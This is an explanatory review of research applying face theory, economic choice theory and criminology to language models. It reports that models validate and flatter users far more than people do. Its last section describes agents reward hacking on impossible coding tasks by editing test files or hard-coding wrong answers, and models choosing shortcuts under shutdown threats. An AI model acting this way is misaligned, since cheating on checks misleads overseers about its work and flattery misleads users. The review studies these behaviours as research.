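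Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them. On the open-ended requests, the models validated the user in 72% of replies (humans 22%), gave indirect advice in 84% (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (humans 60%). They left the doubtful assumptions unchallenged 86% of the time. In 48% of the paired conflicts, the models told each party that it was not at fault.

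That last figure varied widely between models, from 68% for Llama-3-8B to 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with GPT-5 at 22%. The two lowest scores are less impressive when broken down. Claude failed to give a clear verdict on at least one side in 51% of the pairs. Gemini blamed both narrators in 27% of them, and agreed with the forum about both sides in only 41%, compared with 73% for GPT-5. A model can get a low moral sycophancy score by avoiding clear verdicts or by blaming both sides, neither of which is much use to someone who wants advice.

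Face theory also predicts that a model protecting the user's face will affirm less when the story is about somebody else. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, the models' excess validation on open-ended requests fell from 50 to 40 percentage points. But the share of conflicts in which the models cleared both parties rose slightly, from 48% to 54%. The theory doesn't easily explain this rise, which suggests that some apparent sycophancy is leniency toward whoever's side of the story the model hears. However, many models still addressed the person in the story as "you", which weakens the test.

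The dimensions are also nearly independent, with no correlation between validation, indirectness and framing above 0.21 across the models' replies. Social sycophancy therefore looks more like a combination of distinct behaviors than a single disposition, so it makes sense to report the dimensions separately.

### Later tests

Most researchers test models through an API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Most of the public uses a website or app, where the provider may add its own instructions. For their preregistered study, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models the same ELEPHANT prompts both ways in April and May 2026. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses.

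| Model | All dimensions, API | All dimensions, website | Moral, API | Moral, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4 | 63.8 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1 | 57.4 | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 43.0 |

For three of the four, tests through the API understate what ordinary users get. Tessa's trial had much the same problem, because it tested a different system from the one in use. Klem and Peters could not determine which feature of the websites caused the difference.

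The moral figures are more trustworthy because they don't depend on a model judge. For the other dimensions, Klem and Peters used GPT-4o again, and this time its labels agreed poorly with human labels. Among replies on which two human raters agreed, 30% accepted the user's framing according to the raters, compared with 52% according to GPT-4o's labels. A model judge that was reliable on replies from 2025 may need to be validated again on newer ones.

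In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a request bring out sycophancy. They wrote 300 prompts about romantic relationships, reworded each as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command, and added a second set that presupposed the user was right. The grammatical form made no systematic difference to GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The presupposition mattered more, and the gap widened after the user asked "Are you sure?". In that second reply, both models also became more accepting of the user's premises and moral position, although Gemini's acceptance of the moral position rose much less. "Moral sycophancy" has a different meaning in this study, because human raters judged whether the model challenged the user, and the story was not retold from the partner's side.

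Yes-or-no labels also treat a passing "that sounds hard" the same as a paragraph of praise. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) uses graded levels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic model in that study, as it was in Klem and Peters's study when accessed through the API. The five-level study also found more sycophancy in response to conflicts in personal life than to conflicts at work.

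### Why ELEPHANT and SycEval disagree

Cheng and colleagues noticed that their ranking of models contradicted an earlier one by Fanous and colleagues. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and GPT-4o was among the most, while the earlier study had found Gemini the most sycophantic (62.47%) and ChatGPT the least (56.71%). The two tests therefore seem to lack convergent validity, either because at least one of them is poor or because they measure different things.

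The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the two papers tested different versions of the models. *SycEval* covered Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and the November 2024 version. The gap between the two models on *SycEval* was also under six points. Its overall rate includes every change of answer after an objection, even when the model accepts a valid correction, which is hardly sycophancy. *SycEval* reports that about three quarters of the changes were from a wrong answer to the right one.

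Both rankings are also fragile. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that details of the prompt template, such as the position of a formatting instruction, can change which model looks more sycophantic. For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues repeated the moral test with 858 breaches of etiquette from 75 countries. Gemini now sided with both parties in 49% of cases, about as often as GPT-4o (50%), while DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 65% on the Reddit conflicts to 11%.

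A better comparison comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who ran both tests on the same three open models at successive stages of training. For SycEval they counted only the harmful changes, from right to wrong. Instruction tuning moved the two scores in opposite directions in every model:

| Model | SycEval, before → after | ELEPHANT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
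| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

A single disposition seems unlikely to produce this pattern. A plausible explanation is that instruction tuning makes a model better at keeping a correct answer and also teaches it the considerate tone of an assistant. The comparison is flawed because models without instruction tuning often ramble, so Yang and colleagues had to prompt them differently and discard incoherent replies. The tests also sometimes agree. After all training was complete, OLMo 3 had the highest score of the three on both.

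On balance, the evidence favours treating the two kinds of sycophancy as separate constructs. Face theory groups them because both kinds of reply serve the same function for the user, but replies with the same function can have different causes. A developer who has reduced one kind therefore has to test separately for the other. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that a Llama-8B model tuned for truthfulness remained highly sycophantic on their benchmark.

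### When protecting face becomes excessive

In Goffman's theory, protecting face is not a fault. People do it constantly, and social life would be unpleasant if they stopped. The definition of social sycophancy therefore depends mostly on the word "excessive", and face theory doesn't specify where excess begins.

ELEPHANT counts validation as excessive when models give more of it than people do, so its results depend on which people it compares them with. The top-voted comments on the Reddit posts validated the poster only 7% of the time. Those comments come from strangers writing for an audience that votes on their verdicts, and Brown and Levinson's formula gives reasons to expect that a friend or a therapist would respond differently to the same person. A model might show much less excess validation, or none, if its replies were compared with a therapist's. Cheng and colleagues call the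 crowd's judgements a pragmatic baseline and leave open what an ideal reply would be.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses the model's own judgment as the standard instead of the crowd's. The model first comments on the actions of "the narrator" of a post, then replies to a user who presents the same story as their own. Any shift in its stance counts as sycophancy. This isolates the effect of talking to the person concerned, but a model that excuses everyone would show no shift and so would not be counted as sycophantic.

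Another option is to call face-saving excessive when it harms the user or other people. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, people whose actions a model had validated became less likely to take responsibility and apologise. But users often prefer sycophantic models, so their ratings are a poor guide to when face-saving is excessive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one given the same instructions on tone, which helps to separate the effect of agreement from that of a friendly manner. Such experiments could eventually show which of ELEPHANT's dimensions cause harm. Indirect advice, for instance, may prove mostly harmless.

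Cultural differences make it hard to apply a single standard. Critics have called theories of face ethnocentric for assuming an individualistic, Western style of interaction. ELEPHANT's data are in English and reflect mainly American norms. A suggestion that sounds evasive to a German reader may sound polite to a British one, but the judge would label it indirect for both. When Cheng and colleagues added a line saying that the user came from the US, the UK, Germany or China, the scores stayed about the same, so the models were not adapting to the user's likely expectations. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may partly explain why DeepSeek's website was more consistent in its moral verdicts than its API. But the same company built both, so its cultural setting can't be the whole explanation.

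These objections apply least to the moral dimension. Cultures may disagree about whether the brother or the sister was wrong, but a model that clears each of them in turn isn't applying any norm that blames one of them.

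## Economic theories of choice

Economic theories of choice rely more on formulas than ELEPHANT does. They typically assign each option a number, called its utility, and predict that people will tend to pick the option with the highest utility. If the formula also specifies how utility changes with circumstances, researchers can use it to predict how a language model's choices will change, and that prediction may turn out to be wrong.

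*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models this way. Its predictions come from a theory of human choice in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026), which Shleifer also co-wrote.

### Jam as a staple or a treat

Economists usually explain a choice by a person's tastes and information. Bordalo and colleagues add a third factor, which is the kind of problem the person thinks they are facing. Someone who sees a plain jar of jam in a supermarket aisle is likely to think of "buying" and look at the price. If a shop offers the same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, the same person is more likely to think of "consuming" and pay attention to quality.

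In the theory, the person first matches the current problem to a category of past ones. A category is more likely to come to mind if its usual context resembles the present one and if the person has used it often and recently. For example, someone who used to be poor has many memories in which price mattered, and may still focus on price after their income has risen. The category then determines how much attention the person pays to each feature of the options. Sun and colleagues write the utility of option $j$ as

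$$u_j = \alpha_Q q_j - \alpha_P p_j$$

where $q_j$ is its quality, $p_j$ is its price, and $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ are the attention weights on each.

Suppose the fancy jam costs 4 dollars more than the standard one and is 20 points better on a 100-point scale. Let $\alpha_P = 1$. In a convenience store, where $\alpha_Q$ might be 0.1, the extra quality is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than 4, so the shopper buys the standard jam. In a farm shop, $\alpha_Q$ might rise to 0.3. The extra quality is now worth 6, and the shopper buys the fancy jam.

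Sun and colleagues derive three predictions:

- A context that suggests pleasure (a "hedonic" one) should lead to more premium choices than one that suggests a practical task (a "functional" one).
- The hedonic context should raise the ratio $\alpha_Q/\alpha_P$, which is how much more the shopper would pay for one extra point of quality. In the example it rises from 10 cents to 30 cents.
- Context should matter most when the problem could plausibly belong to either category. A cue is unlikely to turn dish soap into a luxury.

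### The shopping questions

To test these predictions, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write descriptions and prices for 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury. GPT 5.4 then scored the quality of each description without seeing the price. Each question offered two neighbouring versions of a product, such as two chef's knives, and the model being tested had to answer "A" or "B". Each product had four such pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 800 questions.

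A sentence about the shopper came before each question. It was either neutral or one of ten cues, which form five pairs based on consumer research:

| Cue | Hedonic version | Functional version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity, or a possible upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
| Shop | A curated page with staff picks | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card | An ordinary bank account |
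| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | What the product would be like to use | Completing the purchase and comparing trade-offs |

Asking the 800 questions under 11 conditions gives 8,800 questions. To measure sensitivity to price, Sun and colleagues repeated them all with the premium price multiplied by each of ten factors between 1 and 2. To measure sensitivity to quality, they repeated them all with each of five slightly different descriptions of the premium option. Including the original 8,800, there are 140,800 questions.

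### Why a shift in choices is not enough

A model can make the same choices as people without making them in the same way. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model could achieve this by always picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

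The jam example has a similar problem. Suppose a hedonic cue leaves both attention weights unchanged and simply adds a bonus of 4 to any premium option, perhaps because the training text associates treats with expensive things. The fancy jam's advantage is then 0.1 × 20 − 4 + 4 = 2. Under the theory it is 0.3 × 20 − 4, which is also 2. Both accounts predict that the model will choose the fancy jam, but they make different predictions if its quality improves:

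| Quality gap | Advantage with functional cue | With hedonic cue, if it adds a bonus | With hedonic cue, if it changes attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 points | −1 | 3 | 5 |

Ten more points of quality add 1 to the advantage if the cue is a bonus, but 3 if it changes attention. Sun and colleagues look for this difference with a regression, which they run separately for the price and quality questions:

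$$\ell = \beta_H H + \beta_R \log r + \beta_{HR}\, H \log r + \text{controls}$$

Here $\ell$ measures how strongly the model prefers the premium option, as the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. $H$ is 1 for a hedonic cue and 0 for a functional one. In the price questions, $r$ is the factor that multiplies the premium price. In the quality questions, it is the premium option's quality score divided by the standard option's. The controls cover the pair of options, the type of cue and the order of the answers.

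The model's sensitivity to price or quality is $\beta_R$ under a functional cue and $\beta_R + \beta_{HR}$ under a hedonic one. A flat bonus would appear in $\beta_H$ and leave the interaction term, $\beta_{HR}$, at zero. The theory predicts a positive $\beta_{HR}$ in both regressions. In the price regression, $\beta_R$ is negative because a higher price makes the premium option less attractive, so a positive $\beta_{HR}$ means that price matters less under a hedonic cue, while in the quality regression it means that quality matters more.

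### What the models did

All 12 models chose the premium option more often with hedonic cues than with functional ones, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so. Most of the gap came from functional cues making premium choices less likely, because the models already leaned toward premium options when the cue was neutral.

The interaction terms mostly didn't match the theory's predictions. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't provide logits, which leaves ten models and five pairs of cues, or 50 combinations. The hedonic cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of these. It had the opposite effects in 12%, and only one of the two sensitivities changed as predicted in the remaining 62%. The shop cue had both predicted effects in six of the ten models, and the reason for shopping had both in none.

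These failures don't seem to be due to random answers, because every model preferred lower prices and higher quality under both types of cue. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio increased them by 44 points.

I think the 26% figure makes the theory look somewhat worse than it should, because the criterion behind it is stricter than the theory's prediction that the ratio $\alpha_Q/\alpha_P$ rises. The ratio also rises if a cue makes a model more sensitive to both features, but proportionally more to quality. It certainly rises in the 26% and falls in the 12%, but the reported shares don't show which way it moves in the other 62%. The prediction could therefore hold in anywhere from 26% to 88% of combinations.

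Another difficulty is that some cues also reveal the shopper's preferences. Each question asks which option the shopper should choose, so if the shopper says they don't want to overpay, a sensible adviser would recommend something cheaper, whatever category comes to mind. The payment cue is a better test because the shopper keeps any unspent money either way. It also had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the justification cue.

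Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people have different decision mechanisms. This follows only if the theory is right about people, and the study did not ask people these questions. If people also failed to change their attention as predicted, the result would be evidence against the theory, not evidence of a difference between people and models.

### Ambiguous problems

The theory's predictions about categorization were more accurate. If categories that come up often are easier to use, earlier examples should influence a later choice. Sun and colleagues showed seven of the open models eight unanswered shopping problems about other products before asking a neutral question. The models chose the premium option 49% of the time when all eight problems had functional cues and 74% of the time when all eight had hedonic cues.

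Cues also had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly functional, like measuring tape, nor clearly hedonic, like watercolour paints. They had more effect when the model's preference under the neutral cue was weak. This pattern appeared in the logits as well as the choices, so a flat bonus could explain only part of it. A flat bonus would change more choices when the options are nearly tied, but it should shift the logits by the same amount everywhere. The models seem to respond more to context when a problem is ambiguous, although other theories predict this too. For example, a model that infers what the user wants would learn most from a cue when it is unsure.

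Bordalo and colleagues explain people's sensitivity to context partly by their limited attention. If models had the same limitation, larger models and those that reason before answering should be less sensitive to context. The evidence for this is mixed. The two larger Qwen 3 models responded less to the cues than the two smaller ones, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 responded about three times as strongly as the 4-billion-parameter version. Reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models, and increased it in two. Reasoning also produced the predicted changes in price and quality sensitivity in all four, but reliably only for the focus cue, which is close to an instruction about what to attend to.

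### Prospect theory and what a good fit shows

Researchers often work in the other direction. They collect a model's choices first and then look for the parameter values that make a theory's formula match them. They have done this most often with Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. A common version has a value function and a probability weighting function:

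$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A person values a chance $p$ of receiving $x$, and otherwise nothing, at $w(p)\,v(x)$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses affect the person more than equal gains. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the person overweights small probabilities. A fourth parameter, decisiveness, determines how reliably the person picks the option they value more.

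Suppose a person must choose between an 80% chance of 5,000 dollars and a certain 3,500 dollars. The gamble has the higher expected payoff, 4,000 dollars. But with $\sigma = 0.5$ and undistorted probabilities, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √5,000 ≈ 57 and the certain amount is worth √3,500 ≈ 59, so the person takes the certain amount. If both amounts are losses, both values are negative, and the person gambles because the gamble's value is closer to zero.

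*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on this choice and two others, each framed as gains and as losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 mostly chose the higher expected payoff, regardless of the framing or the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were even more sensitive to both than people were. When a list of past outcomes replaced the stated probabilities, the conversational models moved much further from the highest expected payoff than the leading reasoning models did. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models.

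Those results come from changing the questions. Fitting prospect theory to the answers is less informative, as two versions of the formula show. One is the version above, and the other replaces $\lambda$ and the single decisiveness parameter with separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses. For the human answers to questions with stated probabilities, Ge and colleagues obtained:

| Version | $\sigma$ | $\gamma$ | Mean squared error |
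|---|---|---|---|
| With loss aversion | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| With separate decisiveness | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.004 |

The two rows have the same error to three decimal places but describe very different people. With $\sigma = 0.04$, winning 5,000 dollars is worth only 17% more than winning 100. With $\sigma = 0.87$, it is worth about 30 times as much. Ge and colleagues think the problem comes from the choices between losses, where $\lambda$ multiplies the value of both options. In these choices, strong loss aversion has the same effect as high decisiveness, and the fitting procedure may distort the other parameters to compensate.

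Even a nearly perfect fit may not identify the parameters reliably. The version with separate decisiveness correlates at 1.00 with GPT-5.1's choices and estimates its $\sigma$ at 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes that estimate. For gains, a $\sigma$ below 1 implies risk aversion and one above 1 implies risk seeking, so the estimate and the interval imply opposite attitudes to risk. A good fit shows that a few numbers can summarise these choices, which is useful for comparing models, but other numbers might work too, and the language model may not be calculating values and weighting probabilities. Ge and colleagues describe their parameters as a summary of behaviour, not a definitive mechanism.

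### Checking consistency first

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. The inference requires the choices to be consistent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no fixed set of utilities can describe its preferences, and a trader could keep charging it a small fee to swap each option for the one it prefers.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested for consistency before estimating anything. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios with a single token and no prior reasoning. A model's rule for turning logits into probabilities has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, so they could treat the logits as utilities and read them directly from the open models. But this is true of any model that chooses tokens this way, including one with wildly inconsistent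 preferences, which is why the consistency tests were needed. They then estimated each model's risk aversion, $r$, from

$$V = m - r(s^2 + m^2)$$

where $m$ is a portfolio's expected return in percent and $s$ is the standard deviation of that return. All the models were risk averse, with estimates of $r$ from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 14% and 40%. The formula predicts that the least risk-averse model will choose the second and the most risk-averse model the first. A user who asks for a portfolio without mentioning risk may therefore get a different one depending on the model.

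The models did well on several consistency tests. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. They did worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a worse third option is added. A score of 1 means no change, and the models' scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

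Gemma 4 31B, the model with that lowest score, was also the open model that the formula fitted best ($R^2$ = 0.977). Both can be true because Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula only to menus with two portfolios, and averaged over both orders to remove any preference for a position. The fit is good evidence about how Gemma ranks pairs of portfolios under those conditions, but it is little evidence about how strongly Gemma will prefer one of them when the menu is longer. This matters most when two portfolios are nearly tied, since a small change can then reverse the choice.

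### Fairness and patience

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used revealed preference to study fairness. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share $p$ of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A should offer nothing. To explain why people often offer something, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a theory of inequality aversion. In this game, the value of an offer to A is

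$$v(p) = (1-p) - g\max(1-2p,\,0) - e\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

where $g$ is A's dislike of having more than B and $e$ is A's dislike of having less. With $g = 0.3$, A values keeping everything at 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and an even split at 0.5, so A keeps everything. With $g = 1.5$, roughly the estimate for Microsoft's Phi 4, keeping everything is worth −0.5 and A splits the pot.

Most of the open models in the study offered about half the pot, and Cook and colleagues estimated that they were more averse to inequality than people usually are. But the offers depended heavily on the wording. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51% when asked to play the part of player A, but suggested offering about 6% when asked to advise player A. Rewording the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs also moved offers toward zero. Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only the payoffs, so it can't explain either change unless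 $g$ changes too. Some models also mentioned game theory when explaining their offers, and may have been repeating text about such experiments from their training data.

The theory fitted the offers well, but this is weak evidence for it because, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge, it can fit almost any behaviour in this game. An offer of nothing implies a low $g$, and an offer of half implies a high one.

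Their test of patience was easier to fail. A model played an unemployed worker who received a daily benefit and had to accept or reject a series of job offers. Accepting a job meant earning its wage permanently. How low an offer the worker accepts reveals the discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one dollar tomorrow. If $w$ is the wage, $b$ is the benefit and $E[v]$ is the expected value of the next offer, the worker should accept when

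$$\frac{w}{1-\delta} \ge b + \delta E[v]$$

No discount factor can justify accepting a wage below the benefit, yet nearly all the models did so at least occasionally. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost anything. For the other models, the average estimates of $\delta$ were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. A $\delta$ of 0.5 means valuing 100 dollars tomorrow at 50 dollars today, and 100 dollars in ten days at about 10 cents, which is more impatient than most people are.

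Here too, the estimates depended on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was about 0.18 when the task was to sell a financial asset and about 0.64 when the same underlying problem was described as finding a job. An estimate from one task would have predicted the model's choices in the other poorly.

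## Criminological theories and rule-breaking by AI agents

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that acts through tools over several steps, to write a function that identifies leap years. The specification gives the correct rule, under which 1900 was not a leap year, but one of the five automatic tests passes only if the function says it was. The company will accept the work when all five tests pass. The agent can leave that test failing, or it can cheat by editing the test or adding a line that returns the wrong answer for 1900. AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because it raises a system's measured score without achieving the goal behind it.

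Criminologists have long studied people who can't reach a goal honestly. Their theories differ on which conditions lead people to break rules, so each gives experimenters different conditions to vary. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, drew hypotheses about language models from five of these theories, and two other research groups used theories of fraud.

### What the theories predict

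In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that people break rules when their culture stresses a goal, such as wealth, but blocks the legitimate ways of reaching it. One response is "innovation", in which people keep the goal but pursue it by illegitimate means. Robert Agnew later moved the explanation from society to the individual. In his general strain theory, people become frustrated when they fail at something important, lose something they value or are treated badly, and the frustration makes rule-breaking more likely.

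Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi attributed crime to low self-control, a character trait that they said stays fairly stable throughout life and leads people to prefer immediate, easy rewards and neglect long-term consequences. Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that people can break rules they accept because they use "techniques of neutralization", excuses such as "nobody got hurt" or "I had no choice", to treat the rule as not applying in that case.

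Routine activity theory, by Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, assumes a supply of likely offenders. It holds that a crime occurs when one of them meets a suitable target and no one able to prevent the act (a "capable guardian") is present. The fraud triangle, which goes back to Donald Cressey's 1953 study of embezzlers, lists three conditions for fraud: pressure, opportunity and rationalization. The fraud diamond adds capability, since not everyone with a motive and an opportunity has the skill to commit fraud.

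| Theory | Prediction for an agent that cannot reach its goal honestly |
|---|---|
| Merton's strain theory | It cheats more when the honest route is closed, and less when the rules get as much emphasis as the goal. |
| General strain theory | It cheats more after failure, criticism or a threat of loss. |
| Self-control | Some models cheat across many kinds of task, and these are the impatient ones. |
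| Neutralization | It cheats more when an excuse is available, and the excuse comes before the act. |
| Routine activity | It cheats less when someone can notice and stop it, whatever its motive. |
| Fraud triangle | It cheats only if pressure, opportunity and rationalization are all present. |
| Fraud diamond | The same, and it must also be able to carry out the act. |

Criminological theories differ in how much they assume about an offender's inner life. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared 11 families of theories with 18 documented incidents and experiments in which AI agents broke their rules. Routine activity theory fitted well because it doesn't need a motive. Merton's theory fitted in part because an observer can see when a route to a goal is blocked. General strain theory did not transfer because its mechanism is negative emotion, which observers can't establish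 from the records. Self-control theory predicts impulsiveness, but the agents in some incidents had worked at a task for 10 to 34 hours. The records include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed and disclosed, so the comparison shows which theories describe it but not what causes it.

### Eight hypotheses

Ozer and Nti tested seven models, first with questions and then with coding tasks. They wrote down their hypotheses before collecting the data and publicly registered the last four. They registered H2c before anyone labeled the answers for excuses, and H3a to H3c before the coding tasks.

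| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1a, self-control | Pressure makes a model more impatient. | Supported |
| H1b, context | The same pressure has more effect as a follow-up than in a fresh conversation. | Supported |
| H2a, strain | A model chooses more shortcuts as pressure increases. | Supported, but only when the model assumes human impulses |
| H2b, framing | A model chooses more shortcuts when asked to assume human impulses. | Supported |
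| H2c, neutralization (registered) | Answers that choose a shortcut contain more excuses. | Supported |
| H3a, innovation (registered) | Pressure increases cheating on impossible coding tasks. | Not supported after correction |
| H3b, guardian (registered) | A note about a human auditor reduces cheating. | Not supported after correction |
| H3c, words and actions (registered) | Stated willingness to take shortcuts is only weakly related to cheating. | Supported |

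### Impatience under pressure

To measure self-control, Ozer and Nti used a questionnaire on delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value the longer a person has to wait for it. It has 27 items, such as a choice between 11 dollars today and 30 dollars in seven days. In the usual formula, an amount $A$ that arrives after $D$ days has a present value of

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where a higher $k$ means more impatience. Someone who takes the 11 dollars has a $k$ of at least about 0.25.

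All seven models discounted delayed rewards only slightly at first, with median values of $k$ between 0.0003 and 0.006. Under wording that applied pressure, $k$ was 2.8 times as high if the conversation was new, and 12.6 times as high if the model had already answered a plain version of the questionnaire earlier in the conversation. For a model with a $k$ of 0.002, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 94 dollars today. A 2.8-fold rise in $k$ lowers that to 86 dollars, and a 12.6-fold rise to 57 dollars.

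The difference between the two increases suggests that the models were mostly reacting to the conversation. Asking for "honest responses for the same questions" in the follow-up implies that something was wrong with the earlier responses. A model may reasonably take that as a request to answer differently, and Ozer and Nti interpret it similarly. The smaller effect came from four of the seven models. A description of repeated failure and criticism that didn't mention pressure raised $k$ only 1.4-fold, and this effect disappeared when Ozer and Nti excluded questionnaires on which a model gave the same letter for every item.

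Self-control theory describes a stable trait, so a $k$ that changes with the last message is evidence against applying the theory to models, even though H1a passed. Cook and colleagues found similar instability when they estimated patience from job offers and asset sales.

### Shortcuts in hypothetical dilemmas

Ozer and Nti gave models workplace dilemmas with a choice between an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped or quietly using another team's computing capacity. They varied the pressure in five steps, from none to a threat of shutdown. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When the prompt asked them to assume human impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. Under that prompt, each step up in pressure raised the odds of a shortcut by 40%.

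Nearly all of these answers came from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of the human-framed dilemmas without pressure and in 65% of those with a shutdown threat. These two models can therefore portray a stressed person who cuts corners, but the result may not hold without that persona.

The answers that chose a shortcut contained an average of 3.23 techniques of neutralization, compared with 0.02 in the honest answers. Denial of responsibility appeared in 98% of the shortcut answers and the defence of necessity in 94%. Almost any theory of excuses would predict a large difference, because honest answers contain nothing to excuse. Sykes and Matza made the more distinctive claim that the excuse comes before the act and makes it possible. Criminologists have struggled to test this because they usually interview offenders afterwards. Lemieux and Abouzeid point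 out that many agents write down their reasoning before they act. Researchers could therefore check whether agents that acknowledge a rule in their reasoning are more likely to break it if they also write an excuse beforehand.

### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

For the main experiment, Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks like the leap-year example. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. The prompt either applied no pressure, described a history of criticized failures, or threatened shutdown. Half of the prompts also warned that a human auditor would review every file change. Five models each completed all 20 tasks in all six conditions, for a total of 600 episodes. Ozer and Nti classed an agent as cheating when it changed the test file or wrote code that satisfied the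 incorrect test.

| Model | Status | Cheated, of 120 | Edited the test file | Explained the conflict clearly after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Registered | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Registered | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Registered | 103 (86%) | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Registered | 83 (69%) | 18 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Registered | 78 (65%) | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Exploratory | 120 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
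| Kimi K3 | Exploratory | 83 (69%) | 0 | 70 |

Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi after the registered run. They designed the analysis in the last column after reading the transcripts, so it is exploratory for every model.

In the registered analysis, pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76% (p = .046) and the auditor note lowered them by 40% (p = .060). Testing several hypotheses raises the chance of a false positive, so Ozer and Nti had committed to a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test. After the correction, p was .093 for both effects, so the experiment neither establishes them nor rules them out.

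The exploratory results suggest that the averages were weak because effects varied across conditions and models. Among the three registered models that cheated, a history of criticized failures raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the rate under the shutdown threat was 67%. With the auditor note, cheating fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi, but it hardly changed for DeepSeek or Qwen and stayed at 100% for Gemini.

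Ozer and Nti say the effect of criticism is consistent with general strain theory, in which bad treatment leads to rule-breaking. But the shutdown threat had no effect, even though they had matched it to one of Agnew's forms of strain, the loss of something valued. The effect of criticism could also be explained without strain. An agent that has already failed three times has evidence that the obvious honest solution will be rejected, which could make it more likely to try something else even without any equivalent of frustration.

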